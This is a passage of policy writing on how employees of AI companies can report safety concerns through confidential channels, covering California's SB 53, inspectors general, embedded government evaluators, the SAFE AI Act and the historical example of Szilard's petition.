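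Secrecy can limit who receives a report without preventing staff from making it. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees already receive complaints about classified work. California's SB 53 sends reports to a few officials rather than to the public, and exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. An outside evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement and read sensitive files on the company's own computers. The company would need to choose recipients with the right clearance, enough technical knowledge and no stake in meeting the schedule.

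According to Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert, which suggests that the office needed more expertise. LawAI says that the state's outside channels are not required to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where staff could talk to them without sending anything out of the building. But most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

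Government evaluators might also lack independence when the government is the customer. A Pentagon official may have the necessary clearances but also want the model delivered quickly. For military systems, a better recipient of safety concerns would be an inspector general or a congressional committee with its own technical staff.

Closing the channels would not necessarily prevent leaks. Many of the insiders in AIWI's collection complained internally and then went to journalists, who have no clearance. An employee who trusts a confidential recipient has less reason to go to a journalist. But the recipient must also be required to reply. In 1945, for example, the assistant who handled Szilard's petition was cleared to read it, and he put it in a secret file.
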